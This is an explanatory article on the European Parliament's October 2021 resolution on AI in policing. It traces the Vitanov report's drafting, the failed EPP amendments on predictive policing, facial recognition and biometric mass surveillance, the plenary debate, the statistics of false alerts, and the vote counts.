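# The European Parliament's October 2021 vote on Petar Vitanov's report on AI in policing

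## The report and the three amendments to it

In October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the police and the courts. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament. According to Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, 377 members voted for the resolution and 248 against, with 62 abstentions. Parliament opposed using AI to predict who will commit crimes. It called for a pause in police use of facial recognition and a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which means processing the faces or other bodily features of everyone in a public place, not only suspects. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, tabled three amendments that would have softened these positions, but all three failed.

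The resolution is not binding and drew attention mainly because of its timing. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act, a binding law on artificial intelligence. Parliament would soon have to settle its position on it and then negotiate with the member states' governments.

The European Parliament had about 700 members (MEPs) in 2021, who sat by political group, not by country. The groups were the EPP (PPE in official records), the social democrats (S&D, Vitanov's group), the liberals (Renew), the Greens/EFA, The Left, the conservatives (ECR) and the far right (ID). Specialist committees prepare texts, and the whole Parliament then debates and votes on them in plenary. LIBE, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, handles policing. As a rapporteur, Vitanov also wrote reports on subjects other than AI. Parltrack's *5 Reports of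 Petar VITANOV* includes one on a readmission agreement with Belarus and another on infrastructure for alternative fuels.

Other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow a report on their behalf. Patrick Breyer was the shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA, and Cornelia Ernst was the one for The Left. Both signed as shadow rapporteurs, alongside Vitanov, when 25 MEPs wrote to their colleagues before the vote. Their letter, *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues, 2021), urged MEPs to reject the EPP's amendments. The Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache was also a shadow rapporteur (Parltrack, *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2016(INI)*).

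### From first draft to plenary

Vitanov's text was an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes under Rule 54 of its Rules of Procedure without a legislative proposal before it. A lead committee drafts such a report, and other committees may add opinions. The Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, with the Green MEP Marcel Kolaja as rapporteur, and the Legal Affairs Committee, with Angel Dzhambazki of the ECR, both gave opinions on Vitanov's text. Once plenary adopts the report, it becomes a resolution, which states Parliament's position but creates no legal rights or duties. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition*, within three months the Commission must submit or promise a legislative proposal, or explain why it will not.

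LIBE held a hearing on the subject with outside experts on 20 February 2020, more than a year and a half before the vote. Thomas Wahl reports in *EP LIBE* that the discussion centred on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur.

In the same month a LIBE delegation travelled to the United States, and the European Parliament's resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), drew on what the delegation heard there. The police departments of New York City and of Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the delegation that they had phased out their predictive policing programmes because of a lack of effectiveness, discriminatory impact and practical failure, and had turned to community policing instead. Parliament added, without giving figures, that this had led to a decline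 in crime rates. That causal claim fits poorly with the same paragraph's criticism that predictive policing cannot answer "the question of causality".

Tudor Ciuhodaru, a Romanian member of the S&D, wrote the first draft of Vitanov's report. Wahl's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* lists it among the reports that committees discussed in May and June 2020. Ciuhodaru saw great opportunities for AI in fighting crime, but he already wanted a moratorium on police facial recognition, meaning a suspension until certain conditions are met. He also wanted compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, mandatory audits and a person accountable for every final decision. All of this remained in the adopted text.

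Vitanov's early amendments were cautious. Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* reproduces 18 that he tabled in LIBE in July 2020, and he did not call for a ban on facial recognition in any of them. The closest deals with remote biometric identification, which means matching people at a distance against a database. He wrote only that collecting biometric data for this purpose "may pose specific risks to fundamental rights", with implications that vary by purpose and context. The sentence appears almost unchanged in paragraph 30 of the resolution. He also proposed that police forces should buy only systems whose algorithms they can audit, which became part of paragraph 17.

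Members tabled 348 amendments to the file, by Parltrack's count. They added enough text that the draft's paragraph 13, on impact assessments, became paragraph 20. One amendment described modern criminal law as reacting to offences after they occur, not treating everyone as a potential danger in need of constant monitoring. It became recital Q, one of the reasons given at the start of the resolution. Another, to one of the committee opinions, would have let each member state decide on the use of AI in policing. It has no counterpart in the final text, in which Parliament asked instead for uniform safeguards across the Union.

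Parliament as a whole had been more hesitant months earlier. In a resolution of 20 January 2021 on civil and military AI, it asked the Commission only to assess a moratorium on facial recognition, according to Wahl's *EP Input on AI*.

LIBE adopted Vitanov's report on 29 June 2021. The vote was 36 to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. *European Parliament's LIBE Committee adopted a New Draft Report* notes that the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces a few weeks before. In a statement carried by the European Business Review, Vitanov welcomed the committee majority's recognition of the "inherent danger" of predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance.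 LIBE tabled the report for plenary on 13 July as A9-0232/2021. Parliament provisionally scheduled the debate for the September sitting, then moved it to 4 October.

### What Parliament asked for

The resolution has 17 recitals and 36 numbered paragraphs, the last of which only instructs Parliament's president to forward it. In recital H, Parliament named areas where AI may help, among them money laundering, terrorist financing, cybercrime and the sexual abuse of children online. In paragraph 18, it encouraged police forces and courts to look for uses for tailor-made systems. The resolution therefore does not reject AI in policing. Much of the rest sets conditions for using it: a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment, periodic audits by an independent authority with results in public registers, and a human decision-maker wherever a decision has legal effect.

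Parliament went further on prediction and biometrics. Its demands there differ in scope and duration, though they are easy to confuse.

Paragraph 24 states that software can find patterns in data but cannot reliably predict what an individual will do, and so cannot be the sole basis for an intervention. Parliament also opposed any police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics in order to identify people likely to commit a crime. A map that shows where burglaries cluster without naming anyone is a different kind of tool, and Parliament listed "crime hotspot analytics" separately in recital M. Whether paragraph 24 covers such maps is open to argument, since location is among the characteristics, but its closing words about identifying people suggest that it does not.

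In paragraph 25, Parliament distinguished three uses of facial recognition. Verification compares a live face with the photo in an identity document, identification matches a photo against a database, and what Parliament called detection picks out faces in real time from sources such as CCTV and matches them to databases. The moratorium in paragraph 27 applies to police systems "that have the function of identification". This is more naturally read as covering both real-time identification, as people pass a camera, and retrospective identification, which is done later from recordings. A strict reading alongside paragraph 25 would leave out live scanning, but Parliament can hardly have intended that, because matching a passer-by to a database also identifies the person.

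The moratorium has one exception, for systems that the police use strictly to identify victims of crime. It has no end date. It would last until all of the following hold:

- the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights;
- the results are free of bias and discrimination;
- the law provides strict safeguards against misuse, together with strict democratic control and oversight;
- there is empirical evidence that deploying the technology is necessary and proportionate.

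Parliament named no body to decide when the conditions for ending the suspension have been met. Those conditions, full compliance and no bias, are demanding enough that a government hostile to facial recognition could keep the suspension going indefinitely. Still, the paragraph is formally a suspension, and calling it a ban on police facial recognition overstates it.

Paragraph 26 contains a permanent prohibition on the automated recognition in publicly accessible spaces of "other human features", such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice. The prohibition does not cover faces. Parliament attached no exception to it and did not confine it to the police. On paper, Parliament therefore treated a camera that recognises people by their walk more severely than one that recognises them by their face, at least where the use falls short of mass surveillance.

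Paragraph 31 deals with mass surveillance. Parliament began with EU-funded research, citing iBorderCtrl, a "smart lie-detection system" that questioned travellers by webcam before their trip and analysed 38 small facial movements. It was tested in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Parliament then called on the Commission to bring about a ban on processing facial images or other biometric data for law enforcement wherever this "leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". The Commission should do so through legislation or other means and, if necessary, by taking member states to court through infringement proceedings. Parliament also called on the Commission to stop funding biometric research or deployment likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance in public spaces.

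This ban has no exceptions and no conditions under which it would end. Its scope depends on the term "mass surveillance", which Parliament did not define. In paragraph 6, however, Parliament said that mass surveillance using AI "by definition" fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, which EU law uses to judge limits on fundamental rights. On that view, no emergency or court order could justify it.

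In paragraph 28, Parliament sought to ban police forces from using face databases that private companies run. Parliament's example was the company Clearview AI, whose database, by Parliament's account, held more than three billion pictures collected illegally from social networks and other parts of the internet. Parliament also wanted member states to make police forces disclose whether they used Clearview or an equivalent. The ban is based on where a database's pictures come from, so it would apply even without mass surveillance, such as when a detective uploads a single photograph.

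Two paragraphs concern bans outside this group. Paragraph 16 calls for a ban on using AI to propose judicial decisions, and in paragraph 32 Parliament supported a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals. The EPP's amendments did not apply to either paragraph, or to those on gait and voice and on private databases.

### The EPP's three amendments

Each amendment targeted a single paragraph, and Parltrack's list of recorded votes shows which one. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* quotes the disputed wording and attributes the amendments to the EPP group, whereas Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* attributes them to "some EPP group MEPs". All three amendments failed, so the adopted resolution keeps the committee's wording of these paragraphs.

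| Paragraph | Committee's text | EPP amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 24, predictive policing | Opposes police use of AI to predict which people are likely to offend | Amendment 1: police to use it with "the utmost caution", when all necessary safeguards against bias are in place |
| 27, facial recognition | Moratorium on police identification systems, except to identify victims, until four conditions hold | Amendment 2: no moratorium; better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight, so that use is necessary and proportionate |
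| 31, mass surveillance | Ban on biometric processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public; end to funding for it | Amendment 3: no ban where strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with prior judicial authorisation and limits of place and time; end to funding only for surveillance that breaks EU and national law |

The resolution had no legal force, so the amendments would have changed Parliament's stated position but not what police forces could lawfully do.

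Amendment 1 would have changed the report's opposition to predictive policing into conditional acceptance. A police force that scored individuals for their risk of offending could then have cited Parliament in support, if it could show that it had dealt with bias. The amendment, as Computer Weekly quotes it, required safeguards "to eliminate enforced bias". The strictness of this condition depends on the meaning of "enforced bias", which is unclear but presumably refers to bias that a system takes from past policing and then strengthens. In paragraph 23 of the report, members had stated that racist incidents in the training data will "inevitably" lead to racist results. The amended report would therefore have made acceptance of predictive policing depend on removing a bias that Parliament considered unavoidable for at least some data.

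The second amendment resembles the committee's text in referring to technical standards, democratic oversight, necessity and proportionality, but the two differ on whether police may use identification systems before those conditions are met. Paragraph 27 calls on police to stop using the systems, including any facial recognition already running in 2021, until someone shows that the conditions hold. The amendment would have let police keep using them while standards and oversight improved. It would therefore have shifted the burden of proof from those who want to use the technology to those who object to it.

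Amendment 3 would have made the largest change, because it replaced an unconditional ban with conditional permission. A city could have scanned every face at a railway station for a day if a judge had agreed beforehand and the purpose was specific enough. The new funding clause would have called for an end to funding only for projects that contributed to surveillance inconsistent with EU and national law, so research into lawful mass surveillance could have continued with EU money.

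The amendment could also have made the report inconsistent, because it did not change paragraph 6. If plenary had adopted the amendment and kept that paragraph, Parliament would have held both that mass surveillance can never be necessary and proportionate and that it is acceptable when strictly necessary. Members voted on paragraph 6 separately and in two parts, so they had the chance to remove some of it.

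### The Commission's rule on live identification

The conditions in Amendment 3 resembled a rule already in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was then less than six months old. Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where strictly necessary to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find or identify suspects in serious criminal cases. Each use needed "an express and specific authorisation" from a court or an independent authority, according to recital 21, which is reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The prohibition did not apply to retrospective identification or to private companies acting for their own ends. Biometric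 Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit biometric mass surveillance with AI Act* describes how European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and its allies later pressed to extend the prohibition to all public and private actors.

Amendment 3 would therefore have brought Parliament close to the Commission's position before negotiations on the law had started. The committee's text was some distance from that position. The Commission listed exceptions for victim searches, terrorist attacks and suspects, but only the first has an equivalent in the moratorium in Vitanov's report. The moratorium also covers searches of recorded footage, which the Commission had left outside its prohibition.

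## The arguments for and against a ban

Parliament debated Vitanov's report on the evening of Monday 4 October 2021. The verbatim record includes speakers from all seven political groups (European Parliament, 2024). Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner for home affairs, spoke for the Commission. Two open letters against the EPP's amendments have the same date, one from 25 MEPs, including Vitanov, and the other led by EDRi. *EDRi and 41 human rights organisations call on the European Parliament* (Chander and Jakubowska, 2021) lists 39 signatories to the EDRi letter on the day and 42 in the end.

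No speaker defended mass surveillance by name. Johansson said the EU had no room for it, and Tom Vandenkendelaere, speaking for the EPP, said he did not want to give the police "carte blanche". They disagreed over scanning a crowd to find one person, which requires a live facial recognition system to process every face that passes. Vitanov's side considered this mass surveillance whatever the purpose, while the EPP thought safeguards could make the scanning acceptable.

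### Anonymity in public places

Vitanov argued that people in a crowd have a "group anonymity", which disappears once a camera can recognise any of them. Some would then stay away from strikes and demonstrations. People may change what they do merely because they believe the police could identify them, so this harm can occur without an arrest or a mistaken match.

Brando Benifei of the S&D, who was leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, added that a power may be safe in one country and dangerous in another with a weaker separation of powers. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* cites a later case that supports him, Hungary's plan to identify people who march at Budapest Pride. The Hungarian authorities were targeting the gathering itself rather than a suspect hiding in it.

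Marcel Kolaja of the Greens/EFA said that journalists cannot do investigative work safely under mass surveillance, and that facial recognition would give oligarchs another means of persecuting them. The night before he spoke, an investigation by 600 reporters had revealed, among other things, that the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, had used offshore companies to buy a castle in France. Kolaja also mentioned the murders of two journalists in the EU that year. He gave no example of anyone using facial recognition to find a reporter.

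Vandenkendelaere responded by calling for limits on when and where the police may use the technology. Johansson pointed out that EU data protection law already forbids processing biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. Both responses deal with misuse better than with the risk of deterring people from protesting, because a demonstrator who sees a camera cannot tell whether a judge has authorised it or what the police are using it to find.

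### Suspicion before a crime

Vitanov opposed predictive policing on the basis of the presumption of innocence. He said that systems that score people for risk treat them as criminals before they have done anything. He asked his opponents to imagine telling a single mother, who works 12 hours a day and cannot afford to leave a poor neighbourhood, that her children are potential criminals. Kim Van Sparrentak of the Greens/EFA described police bursting into the home of someone a computer has flagged, who must then prove their innocence.

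Johansson replied that EU law already guarantees the presumption of innocence, a fair trial and an effective remedy. The presumption legally protects people whom the authorities suspect or accuse of an offence. Someone whom the police watch more closely because of a score may never be suspected or accused, so Vitanov was extending the principle beyond its usual scope. There is good reason to extend it, though, since a person whom the police repeatedly stop because of a score suffers for something they have not done and gets no trial at which to contest it.

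Eugen Jurzyca of the ECR argued that lawmakers should compare human and algorithmic decisions honestly and choose whichever works better. Police officers and judges also make mistakes and discriminate, so an algorithm's errors do not prove that people would do better without it. His example was New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention, in which judges consult a risk score when deciding whom to hold before trial. However, the state largely gave up cash bail at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the results to the algorithm. Jurzyca also overstated the report's position when he said that it would ban AI wherever a decision could have legal effect. The text's general rule is that a human must make such decisions.

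Benifei said that neither human oversight nor error-free data could make predictive decisions about people compatible with fundamental rights. Dragoş Tudorache of Renew, whose view was closer to Jurzyca's, wanted to invest in the technology until it was good enough to reduce the biases in policing.

Like the resolution, Van Sparrentak credited community policing with a fall in crime where it had replaced predictive software. Her examples were New York City and Boston, while the resolution's were New York City and Cambridge. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP responded to such foreign examples by suggesting that the racism there did not lie in the algorithms. Even if he was right, the software could still reproduce that racism, because it learns from police records.

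### Safeguards in place of a ban

The EPP's general argument was that criminals use AI too. Jeroen Lenaers wanted the EU's 1.5 million police officers to be able to use AI to find fugitives, forecast crime and detect counterfeit goods and money. Johansson said the police could not "bring a knife to a gunfight". She said police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations in a year. An officer looking at one picture a second, eight hours a day, would need more than 2,000 years to view it all.

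These are good reasons for the police to use AI, but they hardly bear on the disputed paragraphs. Software that sorts seized pictures is not used to scan public spaces, and Parliament had itself listed online child abuse among the areas where AI may help. Van Sparrentak made a related point, telling the EPP that "an AI camera will not detect radicalisation". Vandenkendelaere addressed the dispute more directly than his colleagues, saying he wanted the police to have facial recognition in public spaces, provided that fundamental rights were guaranteed and there was no room for bias.

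He proposed judging each use in its context, by its necessity and proportionality, instead of banning a tool. This approach is attractive because a ban treats searching for a kidnapped child the same as tracking a protester. Tomislav Sokol, also of the EPP, would have limited facial recognition in public places to much the same exceptions as the Commission had proposed, such as finding a missing child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Zarzalejos opposed absolute prohibitions and preferred guarantees such as prior authorisation by a judge.

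In *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!*, the 25 MEPs called such requirements a "fig leaf". Their objection is best read as one about what a judge can control, since they did not argue that judges would approve requests carelessly. A warrant to tap a telephone limits the tapping to one line, but live facial recognition scans everyone who passes, even if the warrant is for one suspect. The judge can shorten the operation or move it, but cannot confine it to the suspect. Whether that is proportionate depends on how much a scan harms people whom the system does not flag and whose data it deletes at once. The EPP thought the harm could be small enough, but the MEPs thought it never could, and cited the EU's Court of Justice, which they said had consistently annulled indiscriminate bulk processing of personal data.

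Cornelia Ernst of The Left feared that facial recognition would gradually spread into everyday police work, even if lawmakers began with narrow exceptions. Mislav Kolakušić, who belonged to no group, predicted that a measure for criminal cases would end in the tracking of every citizen. This fear has a practical basis because a city needs the same cameras and software for a rare emergency as for daily use, and once it has bought them, only the law prevents wider use.

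In their letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, EDRi and its allies said the amendments would undermine privacy and other rights, including the rights to a fair trial, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly.

The 25 MEPs also said there was "not a single example" of live biometric surveillance preventing a terrorist attack, and nobody in the debate produced one. The lack of examples weakens the case for the technology only somewhat, because attacks are rare and few European police forces had used live systems for long. It also leaves open whether such systems can find missing children or fugitives.

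### Johansson's position and the doubts in Renew

Johansson agreed with Vitanov on mass surveillance and social scoring, and with the EPP that the police need facial recognition. She favoured the Commission's proposal, which had a few exceptions allowing live identification and strict requirements for other high-risk uses. She was nearer to the EPP on the question that divided the chamber, because Benifei wanted to delete those exceptions.

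The liberals disagreed among themselves. Svenja Hahn accused the EPP of putting its "surveillance dreams" above fundamental rights, and Karen Melchior asked Johansson where the legal framework for strict safeguards was. Fabienne Keller said AI was an asset in criminal investigations, provided that judges supervised it and its use stayed proportionate. Maite Pagazaurtundúa supported the report as a basis for further work but had doubts about paragraph 27, the moratorium on facial recognition. She would have allowed the technology under strict judicial control, and argued that impunity also harms victims' right to justice.

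Johansson and Keller each described a case that seemed to show what the police would lose under a ban. Johansson's was the shooting of the Dutch crime journalist Peter R. de Vries in July 2021. She said the police had part of the getaway car's registration number, used "state-of-the-art camera systems" to find and stop the car on the motorway, and caught the suspects within an hour. Reading number plates is not biometric identification, and none of the paragraphs that the EPP wanted to change would have prevented the practice.

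Keller said that AI and facial recognition had helped investigators to identify, locate and arrest the alleged terrorists after the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015. An investigation after an attack does not show what live scanning can do. The moratorium also covers recorded footage, however, so her example is a stronger argument against the moratorium than against the ban on mass surveillance.

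### How 99% of alerts can be false

The 25 MEPs wrote that these technologies had "false alarm rates of up to 99%". The figure makes sense only as the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of innocent people who are flagged. Nearly all alerts can be wrong even when the system flags very few people.

A live facial recognition system scores each face for its similarity to the pictures on a watchlist and raises an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that 100,000 people walk through a station and one of them is on the watchlist. The system wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent people (the false-match rate) and has a 90% chance of flagging the wanted one (the hit rate). It will produce about 100 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. About 99% of the alerts will be wrong, even though 99.9% of the innocent people pass unflagged.

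The result depends mainly on how rare wanted people are and how low the false-match rate is:

| Wanted people among 100,000 | False-match rate | Hit rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
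| 1 | 0.001% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |

A perfect hit rate would barely reduce the share of alerts that are wrong, while a hundredfold cut in false matches would reduce it a great deal, but only to about half. The police can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* explains that the software will then miss more of the people they want.

The MEPs' figure probably comes from a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Their letter links to a column in Unstatistik, a German series on misleading statistics. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites that series in *Sind wir risikokompetent?* alongside a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The German interior ministry gave the same rates for Südkreuz, according to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance*. With one wanted person among 100,000, these rates would produce 100 false alerts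 and 0.8 true ones, so again 99% of alerts would be false. Other accounts of the trial give higher false-positive rates, with Liberties, a campaign group, reporting 0.3% and AlgorithmWatch about one person in 200, or 600 false reports a day.

Confusion over these rates can also make the technology look better. Gigerenzer quotes an unnamed MEP who took an error rate of 0.1% to mean a hit rate of 99.9% and called it optimal. Fortune's *Privacy, bias and safety* (2020) reported that police in London claimed 0.1% false positives, while an independent evaluation found 81% inaccuracy. Both numbers can be right, because the police divided the errors by all the faces they scanned, while the evaluators divided them by the number of matches.

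Recent trials had far lower false-match rates than the example. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and got nine wrong alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-matching software. At that rate, about one in 150,000, slightly more than half of the alerts would be right if one in 100,000 passers-by were wanted and the hit rate were 90%. The British Transport Police had an even lower rate, with one false alert in more than 330,000 faces. But Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) points out that they had no correct alerts, perhaps because nobody on the watchlist came by. The campaign group considers the result a failure, and a defender of the technology could call it an almost harmless one. Neither view settles whether it was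 proportionate to scan 330,000 people for no result.

### Whether officers catch the mistakes

Johansson responded to the problem of false alerts by saying that experts must confirm each potential match before the police act, and that AI may not decide to arrest anyone. If an operator dismisses 99 of 100 alerts after a glance at the screen, the false alerts do much less harm to innocent people than if the police acted on every one. A face match is also easier to check than many other automated suspicions because an officer can ask the person for an identity document, though when the match is false, this still means stopping someone who has done nothing wrong.

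The answer depends on officers doing the checks properly, and some do not. Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Others made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. In Florida, police treated possible matches as enough grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

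The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 after a mistaken match. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so a brief check should have cleared her.

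The British inspectors looked only at retrospective searches, so their findings do not measure how well officers check live alerts. But the findings do count against Johansson's general assurance and support including recorded footage in the moratorium. Nine cases are few for a country the size of the United States, but the number covers only the errors that came to light.

### Accuracy and bias

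Vitanov said AI could produce racially biased results: "We actually know for sure that this is the case." He cited evidence of higher error rates for people of colour, which the American Civil Liberties Union had given the US Congress in 2019. Angel Dzhambazki of the ECR mocked the idea of biased AI, asking whether anyone supposed that AI was racist or misogynist. But software does not need opinions to fail more often on some faces than on others; its developers may simply have trained it on too few of them. In its *Call on the European Parliament to uphold fundamental rights*, ERGO Network similarly feared that predictive policing and mass surveillance would expose Roma to more racism.

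The 25 MEPs wrote that facial recognition was significantly less accurate for African American women, linking to a 2019 study by NIST, the US government's standards institute. This was true of many algorithms but not all. NIST also found that, in database searches, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were among the most accurate overall. A police force could therefore reduce the bias by choosing better software, which is a point in favour of the EPP's approach.

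The software has since improved. Johansson claimed in the debate that AI was ten times more accurate than other technologies, but did not say at what task. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother provide better evidence. They show how often one American developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 fail to match two photos of the same person when the threshold allows one false match in a million comparisons. Grother reports "broad durable gains" and warns of the risk of using old algorithms. But a live system compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so even at that threshold, a list of 1,000 people gives a roughly 0.1% chance of a false alert per passer-by, as in the example above.

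Error rates still differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025, tracks how errors vary with age, sex and race when one photo is compared with another, but not when a database is searched. The British inspectors found that the algorithm for retrospective searches remained more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites research behind a facial recognition pilot on London police officers' phones, in which Black women had the highest false-positive rate, at 9.9%. This shows that a low average can hide a much higher rate for one group, but it does not mean that a station camera would flag one Black woman in ten, because the rate depends on the threshold and the size of the database.

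Better software could eventually meet the moratorium's condition that results be free of bias, but it would not address Melchior's objection. She told the chamber that the question was not only one of "getting the technology good enough". A camera that identifies every demonstrator correctly takes away more of their anonymity than one that makes mistakes.

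## The votes of 5 and 6 October and how they were reported

Some accounts date the resolution to 5 October 2021 and others to 6 October. Members voted on it on Tuesday the 5th, but Parliament announced the result and the text's adoption on Wednesday the 6th.

At the start of Monday's sitting, Parliament agreed to split the week's votes into parts, depending on the number of amendments and requests for separate votes. The European Parliament's Polish-language minutes of that sitting, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 4 października 2021 r* (2022), give the sequence for Vitanov's report. Members voted on the amendments in Tuesday's first voting session, learned the results later that day and voted on the whole text in a second session. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), the first session interrupted a debate on Belarus and the second followed a debate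 on the Arctic.

The European Parliament's minutes for Wednesday, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 6 października 2021 r* (2022), show that the sitting opened at 9.02 with Roberta Metsola, a vice-president, in the chair. She read out the previous evening's results, and the report became adopted text P9_TA(2021)0405. Parliament held 58 roll-call votes that day, recording each member's choice by name, but none was on Vitanov's report.

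Parliament's summary and Pingen's *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (2021) use the date of the announcement, while the vote database HowTheyVote.eu uses the date of the vote. EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police* gives Tuesday as the day of formal adoption, but only the vote took place that day. Agence Europe went to press on Tuesday without the final result and relied on unnamed sources, who correctly predicted that the report would pass.

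### The counts

Parltrack lists six roll-call votes on the report: one on each of the two parts of paragraph 6, one on each of the EPP's three amendments, and one on the whole text. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, reported that the text passed "in its original form", which means both parts of paragraph 6 survived.

Parliament rejected amendment 3, which would have allowed biometric mass surveillance under certain conditions, by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to *Historic moment*, a press release that Patrick Breyer, the Green shadow rapporteur, issued on Tuesday. Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* gives the same figures, but Breyer had supplied them by email, so the article does not independently confirm them.

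| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share on Vitanov's side, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBE, whole text, 29 June | 36 | 24 | 6 | 60.0% |
| Plenary, amendment 3, 5 October | 259 | 403 | 30 | 60.9% |
| Plenary, whole text, 5 October | 377 | 248 | 62 | 60.3% |

The committee and the plenary split on the whole text in almost the same proportions, with about 9% abstaining in each. Committees roughly mirror the political groups' strength in plenary, so the similar results suggest that most members followed their group and few changed their minds over the summer or during the debate.

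The resolution needed a simple majority, meaning more votes for than against, and passed by 129 votes. It would have passed even if all 62 members who abstained had voted against it. For it to fail, 65 of its supporters would have had to vote against it instead. Amendment 3 failed by 144 votes, so 73 of its opponents would have had to change sides for it to pass.

More members voted against amendment 3 (403) than for the whole text (377). At least 26 members who voted to keep the unconditional ban on mass surveillance therefore did not vote for the resolution that contained it. A few may have missed the evening vote, in which five fewer members took part. But abstentions rose from 30 to 62, so some members probably supported the ban and disliked another part of the text, such as the moratorium or the paragraph on predictive policing.

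### How the groups voted

The EPP opposed the report "with just seven exceptions", while the S&D, Renew and the Greens/EFA supported it without exception, according to Rogal's (2021) article in The Parliament Magazine, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*. MaltaToday's *EPP refuses call to ban public facial recognition systems for policing* also lists The Left among the supporters. Malta's Labour members (S&D) voted for the report and its Nationalist members (EPP) voted against it.

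These accounts fit the totals, but members outside the EPP also voted against the resolution. The EPP had fewer than 200 members at the time, so at least 50 of the 248 votes against came from outside the group, probably mostly from the conservatives and the far right. The four groups that supported the report had about 355 members. Even if all of them were present, some 20 votes for the resolution and nearly 50 votes against amendment 3 must have come from elsewhere. Opposition to mass surveillance therefore extended somewhat beyond the left and the liberals.

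Renew, the liberal group, decided the outcome. It had roughly 100 members, and the resolution would have failed if two thirds of them had voted with the EPP. This was conceivable, since Fabienne Keller and Maite Pagazaurtundúa had both argued in the debate for allowing facial recognition under judicial supervision. If Rogal is right about Renew, neither of them voted against the report. The seven EPP members who broke with their group could not have changed the result.

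Rogal wrongly gives the margin as "a majority of 71 votes". It was 129, or 67 if abstentions are counted as votes against.

### Reactions after the result

Vitanov called the vote "a huge win for all European citizens" and said that Parliament had sent a clear signal that fundamental rights are unconditional, "no ifs, no maybes". The moratorium in his report has conditions and an exception for identifying victims, so he presumably meant that police use of the technology must comply with fundamental rights.

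Breyer had already claimed a "historic breakthrough" on Tuesday, between the two voting sessions, and said it would help prevent a "China-style dystopian future". He wanted Parliament to fight for the ban in the AI Act. He also asked citizens to sign Reclaim Your Face, a European Citizens' Initiative (a petition that the Commission must answer if it collects a million valid signatures).

Patrick Breyer also wrote that the Commission "did not propose a ban" in the AI Act. This is true of biometric mass surveillance as he understood it, but it omits the Commission's proposal to prohibit live police identification in public places, with exceptions. Readers of the press release could easily conclude that the Commission had proposed no restrictions on the practice.

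Griff Ferris of Fair Trials called the vote a "landmark result" and said that MEPs had made clear that police "must no longer be allowed" to use AI systems that automate injustice. That reasonably describes what the majority wanted, but the resolution had no legal force, so police forces that were lawfully using such systems could continue to do so after the vote.

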